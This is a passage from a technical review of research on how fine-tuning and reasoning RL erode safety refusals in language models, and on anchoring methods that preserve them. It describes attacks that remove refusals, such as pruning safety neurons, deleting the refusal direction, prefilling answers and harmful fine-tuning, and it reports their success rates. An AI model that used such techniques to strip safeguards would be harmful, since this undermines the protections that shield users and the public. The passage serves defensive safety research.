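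The tables for this experiment don't match that description. Their captions refer to parallel projection, and the scores rise toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as the fraction grows, as they would if the projector kept the directions instead of deleting them. If that is what happened, the tables contain a useful control for the effect of simply shrinking the update. Shrinking was a decent defence for Llama-2-7B, where keeping either half of the directions preserved half or more of the gain in maths but only about a third of the rise in harmfulness. It was a poor defence for Qwen2.5-7B, which kept one or two of the seven points gained in maths and a quarter to almost half of the extra harm.

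Ponkshe and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Projection hardly changed general knowledge scores, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6% on the two models they checked. When they projected one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found no layer where safety could be separated from learning. They saw the same pattern in a Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

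However, they measured harmfulness only in models trained on harmful data. The loss of refusals after purely harmless training, which is the concern with maths and code, could have a different geometry.

### Overlap between updates and between activations

The alignment matrix might simply be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues then compared whole updates with each other. For two matrices, they took the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of each one's squared size, as the columns of $Q_1$ (with $k_1$ columns) and $Q_2$ (with $k_2$), and computed

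$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, inside a space of $d$ dimensions, would overlap by $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$ on average.

If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should undo alignment in the same directions in which alignment training installed it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. When an update from training only on safe answers replaced the alignment update, it overlapped most with the maths update.

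This is good evidence against a large, distinct safety subspace. It's weaker evidence against a small one, since the measure covers only the biggest directions of each update, and refusals might depend on smaller ones. The maths and harmful updates also started from the same model and used the same training recipe, so some of their overlap may be a general response to training on question-answer pairs.

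In their fourth experiment, the researchers collected the last token's hidden states for 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. The hidden states for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for maths. The researchers take this to mean that models have no distinct region of activation space for harmful requests.

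Two sets of hidden states can be separable even when their overlap is high. Suppose the hidden states for harmful prompts are $(10,1)$ and $(-10,1)$, and those for maths prompts are $(10,-1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. In both sets, 99% of the squared size lies along the first axis, so a 95% threshold keeps only that axis for each set and the overlap is 1. The sign of the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. The activation result is therefore compatible with the highly accurate classifiers that Wei's group trained on attention heads.

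It also fits with work showing that deleting a single "refusal direction" from a model's activations stops the model from refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those findings but argue that such a direction controls refusals in one fixed model, at particular layers, and that nobody has shown it to be specific to safety or to stay in place when the weights change. A direction would have to stay in place to serve as an anchor during long training.

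### Safety added as a separate update

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no general data. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.30% to 0.05%, but it also cut the MMLU score from 54.48% to 9.34%, partly because the model refused harmless questions. With LoRA, the attack success rate fell to 0.45% and the MMLU score fell only to 53.49%.

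They explain the difference by how much the updates overlap with the original weights. For each matrix, they took the eight input directions to which the original weights respond most strongly and the eight to which the safety update responds most strongly. They measured similarity as the largest dot product between a direction from one group and a direction from the other. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, even among the most similar matrices. LoRA adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and lowered general performance more.

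Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the largest of 64 such products is usually around 0.04. So the LoRA safety updates overlapped with the model's eight strongest directions not much more than random directions would. But the model uses many more than eight directions, and no update can be perpendicular to all the directions of a full-rank matrix.

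The hidden states provide better evidence for separation. Compared with full fine-tuning, the LoRA updates moved the last-token states less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreaks, although they changed the weights more in most layers.

Mou and colleagues show that one can add refusals without disturbing much else, but not that the refusals a model already has are similarly separate from its other abilities. Their figure of 0.4 for full fine-tuning suggests that refusals from ordinary safety training, which usually changes all the weights, are harder to separate from general ability. They also tested adding safety, not keeping it through later training, and left reinforcement learning for reasoning models to future work.

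*NeST* (2026) goes further in making safety separate by design. It uses activations to identify safety-relevant neurons, groups similar ones, and learns one shared update for each group while every other parameter stays frozen. A developer who trained for safety this way would at least know which parameters the safety update changed.

### Safety that moves during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also stop a model from using its refusal mechanisms without removing them. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted to less influential regions of the parameter space". They correlated the loss on individual examples before fine-tuning with the loss on the same examples afterwards. For the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 across three models, with both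 LoRA and full fine-tuning. For other kinds of text it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

The correlation is a weak measure of safety. If the losses on three harmful examples fall from 6, 8 and 10 to 4, 6 and 8, the model has become much more likely to produce all three, but the correlation is still exactly 1. In addition, HEx-PHI consists of requests, so the losses may mostly reflect how predictable the requests' wording is. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.995 after LoRA fine-tuning, even though its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%.

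Their restoration experiment is more informative. It looks for a small change in the weights that makes the model worse at producing harmful text while hardly affecting the new task:

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ points toward a higher loss on harmful examples, and $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the curvature of the loss on the new task. If the gradient is $(1,1)$ and the curvatures are 10 and 1, dividing the gradient by the curvatures gives an update of $(0.1,1)$, which changes the weight that the task depends on only slightly. This reverses EWC's idea by protecting the new task while restoring safety. In practice, the method approximates the curvature from a few hundred examples and takes three such steps, using 50 harmful examples for the gradient.

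| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on Dolly | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The table gives rates of harmful answers. SaLoRA keeps new features perpendicular to those it associates with safety. The loss on held-out Dolly examples rose only slightly after restoration, from 1.2 to 1.3 on Llama-3.1. Restoration was less complete after full fine-tuning, with the rate of harmful answers falling from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama-2.

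So a small change is enough to restore safe behaviour, which fits Guo's earlier finding that ten safety examples can repair a model. But a capable chat model might learn to refuse from a few examples even if it had never learned to before. Running the same three steps on a base model with no safety training would test this. The recovery was also incomplete. When an attacker wrote the first four tokens of the answer, the restored Llama-3.1 complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 47.4% before fine-tuning and 78.4% after it.

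Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training instead of comparing only the weights before and after. They defined a safety direction as the weight change from preference training on safe answers, and a danger direction as the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful ones. As expected, moving a model along the safety direction made it safer, and moving it along the danger direction made it less safe. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far the accumulated weight change had gone in each direction.

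Movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As the danger projection rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score from a reward model fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the drift slowed. The same drift appeared in three models on two datasets, though Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca.

The model lost its refusals in these runs without its weights moving back along the safety direction, the path by which it had learned them. An anchor that only blocks that movement would therefore have done almost nothing. This agrees with AsFT's basin experiment, in which the harmful and alignment directions were almost perpendicular.

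The danger direction might partly be a general fine-tuning direction, since Wang and colleagues got it from supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as the Dolly runs. The large overlap between maths and harmful updates in Ponkshe's models makes this more plausible. But the direction carries some information about safety. Wang and colleagues scored each harmless example by whether its gradient step pointed more toward danger than toward safety, sorted the examples into five groups of 1,000, and trained a separate model on each group. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the ASR was 71.27% for the riskiest group and 2.55% for the safest. Scoring by the danger direction alone gave 68.36% and 3.82%, and scoring by the safety direction alone gave 27.09% and 6.18%.

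It may therefore be easier to find the weight directions that damage safety than the ones that maintain it. A penalty could target the damaging directions, but if maths training needs many of the same ones, the penalty would also make the model learn maths more slowly.

### Spreading refusals over more neurons

How concentrated safety is in a model's weights depends partly on how the developer trained the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) propose ABS-Align, a method that finds the neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless versions of nearly the same prompt. It freezes these neurons and switches them off in stages, the most important first, while preference training teaches the rest of the model to refuse. At the end it switches them back on, so the model should have more than one way to refuse.

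They then attacked the models by pruning safety neurons again (an attack called TwinBreak) or by deleting the refusal direction from the activations. The table shows how useful the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The pruning score takes the worst answer to each request over five rounds.

| Model | Pruning, original | Pruning, ABS-Align | Direction deleted, original | Direction deleted, ABS-Align |
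|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The ablations suggest that the benefit comes from switching off the right neurons. On Gemma, the pruning score was 0.52 after the same preference training with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and 0.23 with the full method. Tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the full method's score only to 0.27.

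Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't directly measure how widely the new refusals are spread across the network, and they exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against. If the method does spread them, the model should still refuse after losing some of its routes to a refusal, but an anchor would have to cover more of the network to preserve them all. When safety is concentrated, an anchor can cover less of the network, but the safety is also easy to break.

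### Necessary weights and sufficient protection

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model may need certain weights to refuse, as in the pruning experiments, even if those weights alone aren't enough to make it refuse. A low-rank safety update that barely interferes with the rest of the model shows how one could add refusals, but it doesn't show where earlier training put them. Ponkshe's group looked in the weights for the effects of that earlier safety training and found directions that contribute to both maths and harmful answers.

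Even a perfectly separate safety adapter could stop working if training changed the layers around it. Suppose the adapter pushes the model toward refusal in proportion to the incoming hidden state's component along one direction, and that this component is 2 for harmful requests. If later training rotates the representation of harmful requests by 60 degrees, the component falls to 1 and the push is halved, though the adapter is unchanged. A penalty on changes to the adapter's weights would still be zero. The null-space projection in GuardSpace, which holds every layer's output fixed on a sample of harmful prompts, therefore seems more likely to protect refusals than freezing a list of weights.

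Springer and colleagues argue that updates bend toward the sensitive directions as training goes on, which would add a further difficulty. The runs that Wang's group tracked only partly fit this theory. Refusals collapsed late, as it predicts, but the weights moved toward the danger direction from the beginning.

Safety can be partly protected despite this entanglement. Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune prevented much of the safety loss by freezing only a tenth of the rotated coefficients, even though harmful and ordinary prompts probably share many of the frozen directions. Freezing shared directions should slow the learning of anything else that uses them. The slowdown may be small in a short fine-tuning run on an easy task, but a long run that has to change how the model reasons would need to change those directions much more.

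## Where reasoning RL changes the weights

Developers have released many RL-trained models along with the models they started from, so researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what training changed. The changes are small, reach every layer, differ between runs, and depend on the optimizer and number format. Researchers have used these comparisons to study reasoning ability, not refusals, so the consequences for safety have to be inferred.

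### Counting unchanged weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They concluded that RL inherently trains a small subnetwork. If so, a developer could freeze most of a model's weights, perhaps including those that produce refusals, without losing any reasoning ability.

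Much of this apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 0.0078 and 0.0156 it has 128 possible values, 0.000061 apart. A stored weight near 0.01 therefore keeps its value unless training moves it by about 0.00003. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which Zhu and colleagues used in their RL runs, that takes roughly 30 updates in the same direction.

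The counting method made the sparsity look larger still. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But near 0.001 neighbouring bfloat16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a small weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues made the tolerance relative:

$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|\hat w|).$$

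Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so this test treats a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. The table shows some of the counts.

| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed data | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, code | 45.5% |
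| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, mixed data, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL, maths | 91.7% |

Across all their models, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The 53.8% in the table is for DeepScaleR. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted 77.4% of the same model's weights as unchanged with the old tolerance.

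Even an exact count of the stored values that changed misses updates lost to rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed identically, and the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate so that more changes were large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared. RL evidently updates nearly all the weights. SFT changed almost all of them even in the less precise format, so RL's updates must be smaller or cancel more often.

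Rounding still affects anyone who runs the released model in bfloat16, because the model computes with the rounded weights. But many training programs keep a float32 copy of the weights, and an anchor penalty on that copy applies to every small change, including those that rounding will later erase.

The evidence on whether longer training changes more weights is mixed. Among the 1.5B models in the table, the one with the longest run changed the most weights, although its training data were also more varied. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall during one run and level off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged through about 8,000 steps, by their looser count.

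They also tested whether an output KL penalty on training prompts makes RL change fewer weights. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights in a Qwen2.5-7B model stayed unchanged, compared with 68.8% without it. The penalty barely reduced the number of weights that changed, though it may have reduced the size of the changes.

### The same positions in different runs

Zhu and colleagues then asked whether separate RL runs change the same weights. They compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and RL algorithms. For each pair of runs, they computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed. In one middle layer, the overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 for changes scattered at random.

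A Jaccard overlap of 0.58 is moderate. If each run changes 60% of the weights, chance would give an overlap of 0.43. At 0.58, 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The changed positions formed stripes along rows or columns of the attention matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed, so a short trial run might predict where changes will register in a long one.

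Rounding could produce some of this overlap. A weight near 0.1 has to move about 64 times as far as a weight near 0.001 before its stored value changes. Any two runs with small updates will therefore tend to show changes in the same small weights, even if the updates are unrelated. The chance figure of 0.43 doesn't account for this because it assumes that every weight in a layer is equally likely to change.

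To test whether the pretrained weights determine which positions RL changes, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They multiplied the attention value matrix by a rotation and cancelled the rotation in the output matrix. In one of the two layers, they also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the positions that changed in these layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the overlap stayed high in all the other layers. They call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers RL.

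The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the coordinates used to write the weights, but not that RL did anything different in the rotated layers. If $W'=WR$ for a rotation $R$, the gradient becomes $GR$, so plain gradient descent makes exactly the same change to the model's behaviour through different weight entries. For example, an update that changed a single weight would change two after a 45-degree rotation of the axes. The rotation also moves the small weights to new positions, so rounding alone would be enough to cause the loss of overlap. This is a reason to base an anchor on directions, as WSR-Tune does, rather than on lists of individual weights.

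### Principal weights

The best-known claim from this work is that RL avoids a matrix's principal directions, the top singular directions that carry most of its magnitude. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each pretrained matrix from its top singular directions alone and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. They used these as a proxy for high-curvature weights but did not measure curvature. In every layer, RL changed fewer principal weights and more low-magnitude weights than chance would predict.

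The same pattern appeared in six models trained with RL as agents for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping. It also appeared in two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO.

Rounding is again a rival explanation, because principal weights are usually large and large weights need bigger changes to show up after rounding. When Zhu and colleagues left out the principal weights that were also small, the rest overlapped even less with the weights RL changed, which rounding would also cause.

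They also used a measurement that depends less on rounding: how far the top singular directions of each matrix rotated during training. RL hardly rotated them, while SFT rotated them much more. This held for SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B with similar maths scores, so RL seems able to reach the same accuracy with less disturbance. But the rotation can't exceed the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. A small update will rotate the top directions very little whichever way it points, so this comparison doesn't separate the direction of RL's updates from their size.

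In a more direct experiment, Zhu and colleagues chose some of the 1.5B model's weights, froze the rest, and then ran RL. The table gives average accuracy over four maths tests.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
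| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

With the fifth selection, the model's KL divergence from its starting point also stayed closest to that of ordinary training. So a developer can freeze about a quarter of the weights, chosen without any training, and lose almost no performance. The choice of weights matters somewhat, since training only the half outside the principal weights worked as well as training a random three-quarters. But the random selection was only 0.9 to 1.5 points behind the chosen one of the same size, so freezing almost any quarter of the weights seems to do little harm to RL on this model.

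This tolerance would help an anchor that froze a quarter of the weights for safety, if freezing that many were enough. But in tests by Wei's group, freezing even two-thirds of the weights was not enough.

### Bursts of movement in the principal directions

The measurements so far compare weights before and after a whole run, but Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured each update during training. They split each update into a part that involves the top $k$ singular directions of the pretrained matrix, on either the input or the output side, and a remainder that involves neither. On average, the remainder held 93.8% of the update's squared size for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for GLM4-9B. They see this as consistent with the claim that RL works mostly outside the principal directions.

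Their own formula for chance suggests the opposite. In a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an update pointing in a random direction would have an expected overlap of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

With $k=8$, the number of directions the method protects, and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the overlap expected by chance is 0.4%. The measured overlaps were 6.2% and 2.3%, about 16 and 6 times as much. Chance would explain the 6.2% overlap, for Qwen, only if the measurement used about 130 directions. RL's updates lie mostly outside the top directions because nearly all directions do, but they may well favour the top ones more than chance would.

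This doesn't strictly contradict the finding that RL changes few principal weights. One measurement counts the entries that changed, and the other adds up the squared sizes of the changes. An update can move thousands of small weights by one rounding step and still have an unusually large share of its squared size in a few strong directions.

The overlap also rose in bursts, and validation accuracy often fell during or soon after them. To test whether the overlap caused these drops, Yang and colleagues took one update of Qwen3-8B and varied the size of the overlapping part while keeping the update's total size fixed. Accuracy on a tool-use test fell steadily as the overlapping part grew and improved when they removed it. Adding movement in random directions did much less harm. The results support a causal effect for this one update, at least on the task in training.

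Their method, also called GCPO, uses LoRA but projects both sides of the adapter so that it can't touch the top eight directions:

$$\Delta W=\alpha\,(I-\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top)\,L\,R\,(I-\Psi_k\Psi_k^\top),$$

where $\Phi_k$ and $\Psi_k$ hold the top output and input directions and $L$ and $R$ are the trainable low-rank matrices. Any input that lies within the top input directions then gives exactly the same layer output as before training.

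One experiment compared a weight constraint, applied as a projection, with an output penalty during RL, but it measured only capability. On a maths benchmark, GLM4-9B scored 66.5% before training, 72.3% after RL with ordinary LoRA, and 74.6% with the projection. A soft penalty on the same directions gave 71.1%, and a KL penalty on outputs gave 67.8%. The test set had only 50 problems, so the projection's lead over ordinary LoRA is about one problem. The KL penalty did clearly worse, perhaps because it was too strong.

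Much of the benefit to other skills came from LoRA itself. After maths training, Qwen's tool-use score fell by 5.8 points with full-weight RL, rose by 0.2 with ordinary LoRA, and rose by 1.0 with the projection.

The bursts may also depend on the training settings. The GCPO group's ordinary GRPO runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate for three of the other RL methods they compared, and GRPO left GLM4-9B worse at maths than before training. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its adapters in the principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in RL, and that its training often collapsed early at higher learning rates. Both results suggest that large steps in the principal directions destabilize RL, but it is less clear whether small steps do any harm.

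### Shared positions and unrelated directions

Despite the overlap across five runs, RL does not always make roughly the same change to a given model, which makes it hard to design an anchor around an expected change. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two maths models trained from the same weights, once at 1.5B parameters and once at 7B. In nearly every layer, the cosine similarity between the two updates was close to zero.

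The two findings are compatible, because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. If one run changes two weights by $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and the other by $(0.1,\,-0.1)$, they change the same positions, but the cosine similarity between their changes is zero.

The counts for the 7B pair fit this explanation well. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other 23.3%, so they would share 3.3% by chance. They shared 11.5%, more than three times as many. But about half of the shared weights (5.6% of all weights) moved in opposite directions, as expected if the direction of each change were random.

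The near-zero similarity isn't universal. DeepScaleR, trained on maths, and DeepCoder, trained on code, shared 18.5% of their weights, and only about a tenth of those moved in opposite directions. The same developers made both models, so a common training recipe may explain the agreement.

Wu and colleagues' attempt to merge models shows that the directions of RL updates matter. They averaged the weights of the two 7B maths models, which scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a maths benchmark. The averaged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model from which both had started, so adding two half-sized RL updates together was worse than adding neither. A developer who averages an RL-trained model with its aligned reference, as Kim's group did after SFT, would add only one half-sized update, which could turn out better. But the merging result is a reason to check reasoning ability afterwards.

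### The optimizer's part

The number of weights that RL changes also depends on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues ran GRPO with AdamW, the usual choice, and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD only about 0.01%, while average scores over six tests were 69.5% with AdamW and 70.0% with SGD. In a longer run of 500 steps on a smaller model and more varied tasks, AdamW changed 13.3% of the weights and scored 57.1%, while SGD changed 0.16% and scored 56.5%. The accuracy tables leave out the untrained models, so they don't show how much either optimizer improved the scores.

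In this later work, Mukherjee and colleagues accept that rounding suppresses many small updates. They suggest that AdamW makes more of these updates large enough to survive rounding, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

This may also help explain why RL seems to move in directions of low curvature. GRPO scales its advantages so that their variance is at most one. For each weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the reward gradient $g_i$:

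$$g_i^2=\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\hat A\,\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial\theta_i}\Big]\Big)^2\le\mathbb E[\hat A^2]\;\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2\Big]\le F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information on the training problems. A weight with $F_i=0.0001$ has a gradient of at most 0.01, so SGD hardly moves it. AdamW can move it nearly as fast as any other weight. If this reasoning is right, a good part of RL's movement through insensitive weights comes from AdamW and adds little to the reward. An anchor could then suppress that movement without slowing learning much.

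### What an EWC, L2 or KL penalty would do

Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to testing which distance matters. They trained a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing, then used SFT or RL to train it further only on telling even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each kind of distance from the original network. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, the Fisher-weighted L2 distance 58%, and the L1 distance between the weights 34%.

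The Fisher values were computed on the old task, as in EWC, and the KL divergence on the new one. KL still predicted forgetting of the old task better than the Fisher-weighted distance did. For small changes, the full Fisher distance should track KL on the old task almost perfectly, so either the changes were too large for the approximation or the weighting left out important interactions between weights. In language models, KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, but this was measured on general skills such as following instructions, and refusals might not show the same relationship.

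What RL's geometry means for each anchor is a matter of inference. Suppose that the reward pushes the model along one direction with constant force $g$, that the safety Fisher information in that direction is $F$, and that the penalty has strength $\lambda$. The model stops moving when the penalty balances the push:

$$\text{EWC: } d=\frac{g}{\lambda F},\quad D=\frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2F};\qquad\text{L2: } d=\frac{g}{\lambda},\quad D=\frac{g^2F}{2\lambda^2},$$

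where $d$ is the distance moved and $D$ is the approximate KL divergence on harmful requests. With $g=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a direction with $F=0.01$ ends at $D=0.5$ under EWC and at 0.00005 under L2. For $F=100$ the two results swap.

EWC is therefore weakest in directions of low curvature, where much of the weight change during RL apparently happens. In this example, it lets the model move a distance of 10 in the insensitive direction, and over that distance the curvature measured at the start is a poor guide to the actual effect on refusals. An output KL penalty on safety prompts has the same weakness while the changes are small, but it would increase once refusals began to weaken.

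The argument against EWC has a gap, though, because the claim that RL favours low curvature is about the training problems, while EWC's Fisher values come from harmful requests. If refusals are sensitive to some directions that maths answers are not, EWC would strongly resist changes along those directions, where RL would otherwise do damage. Zhu and colleagues inferred the low curvature from principal weights and did not measure it on either kind of prompt.

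A proximal L2 penalty treats every direction equally, so it would limit the long drift through insensitive weights that EWC allows. But it would restrain the movement that improves reasoning just as strongly, and it would be least effective against the rare steps in very sensitive directions. If AdamW causes much of the drift without increasing reward, L2 might hinder learning less in RL than it did in SFT. A test of anchoring during reasoning RL should therefore report the optimizer along with the penalty strength.

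### What a projection would do

Projection with an alignment matrix looks poorly suited to RL. The alignment matrix records how chat training moved the weights, and the 7B maths runs show that even two RL runs on the same kind of problem can move them in unrelated directions. If an RL update is also unrelated to the alignment matrix, projecting a 4096 by 4096 update onto the matrix's strongest 1,024 directions would keep about a quarter of its squared size, and most of the new reasoning ability would probably be lost. The similarity test in Safe LoRA would also flag nearly every layer, since it flags updates whose direction differs too much from the alignment matrix, whether or not they affect refusals. A developer could measure how similar RL updates are to the alignment matrix using released models, without any training.

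GCPO's projection has a different limitation. It protects the principal directions of a weight matrix, which aren't the same as safety directions. Blocking the top eight on each side leaves more than 99% of the space of possible updates free. This protects refusals only if they depend on those eight, and some evidence suggests they don't. Wei's group made a model comply with harmful requests by removing directions that ordinary answers hardly use, and those directions are unlikely to be among the strongest in the matrix.

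In the DPO and SimPO models, preference training produced the same kind of update as reasoning RL, which makes the problem look worse. If safety training with preferences also works mostly outside the principal directions, then refusals and new reasoning skills would share the same large region of the weights. A training run could then undo the safety training without changing any principal direction.

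## Safety after reasoning RL and tests of anchoring during it

Reasoning RL seems to damage refusals much less than supervised fine-tuning does. But the evidence comes mostly from short runs, and some RL-trained models refuse plain harmful requests but fail in situations that ordinary safety tests don't cover. A few groups have also added an anchor to RL training, but most either measured only reasoning or used the anchor to protect reasoning while they trained for safety.

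### Short runs on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues compared six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Other developers had trained three of the six, and Cho's group trained the rest. They also tested OpenThinker and s1.1, two models that other groups had made by SFT from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Every model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails.

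On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score fell by 0.019 after RL and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The share of answers that a classifier marked as harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT. Paired tests found no increase in harmfulness after RL.

The RL average mixes models that had safety training with models that had little or none. The table gives the share of BeaverTails prompts that got a harmful answer.

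| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
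| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not very safe before RL, and its large improvements lower the average. For the three RL models that started from Instruct versions, the published scores give an average rise of 2.3 points over all 1,418 prompts. The 32B model's rise on BeaverTails is about four times its standard error, and its harmfulness score there went from 1.091 to 1.348. A test that pools all six models can therefore miss a real loss of safety in one of them. On the 0 to 4 scale, the average harmfulness score for the three Instruct-based models rose by only 0.02, because the code model's answers became milder.

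Even so, 2.3 points is about a tenth of the rise after SFT. RL's advantage probably isn't an artifact of averaging, but other differences between the runs may explain part of it. The SFT models learned from other groups' reasoning data, while Cho's group did its RL on school mathematics and stopped the runs early. (They name GSM8K as the training data in one place and the harder MATH set in another.) A cleaner comparison would run SFT and RL on the same problems until both reached the same accuracy.

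Their own runs also included an output KL penalty on the training problems, with a strength of 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. They didn't run the same training without it, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped.

### The safety-drift bound

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. Suppose the model first picks a path $r$ for its answer, and each path has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. Maximizing the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence then gives

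$$p^\star(r)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

The change in the probability of a safe answer is the covariance of $s$ and $w$ under the reference model, divided by the average of $w$. If success and safety are independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. For example, a maths checker would give every answer to a harmful request a reward of zero, so $w$ would be 1 for every path.

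This argument treats each prompt separately, but the same weights produce all the answers. Changing a model's answers to maths problems can therefore affect its other answers, which is how training on harmless data damages refusals.

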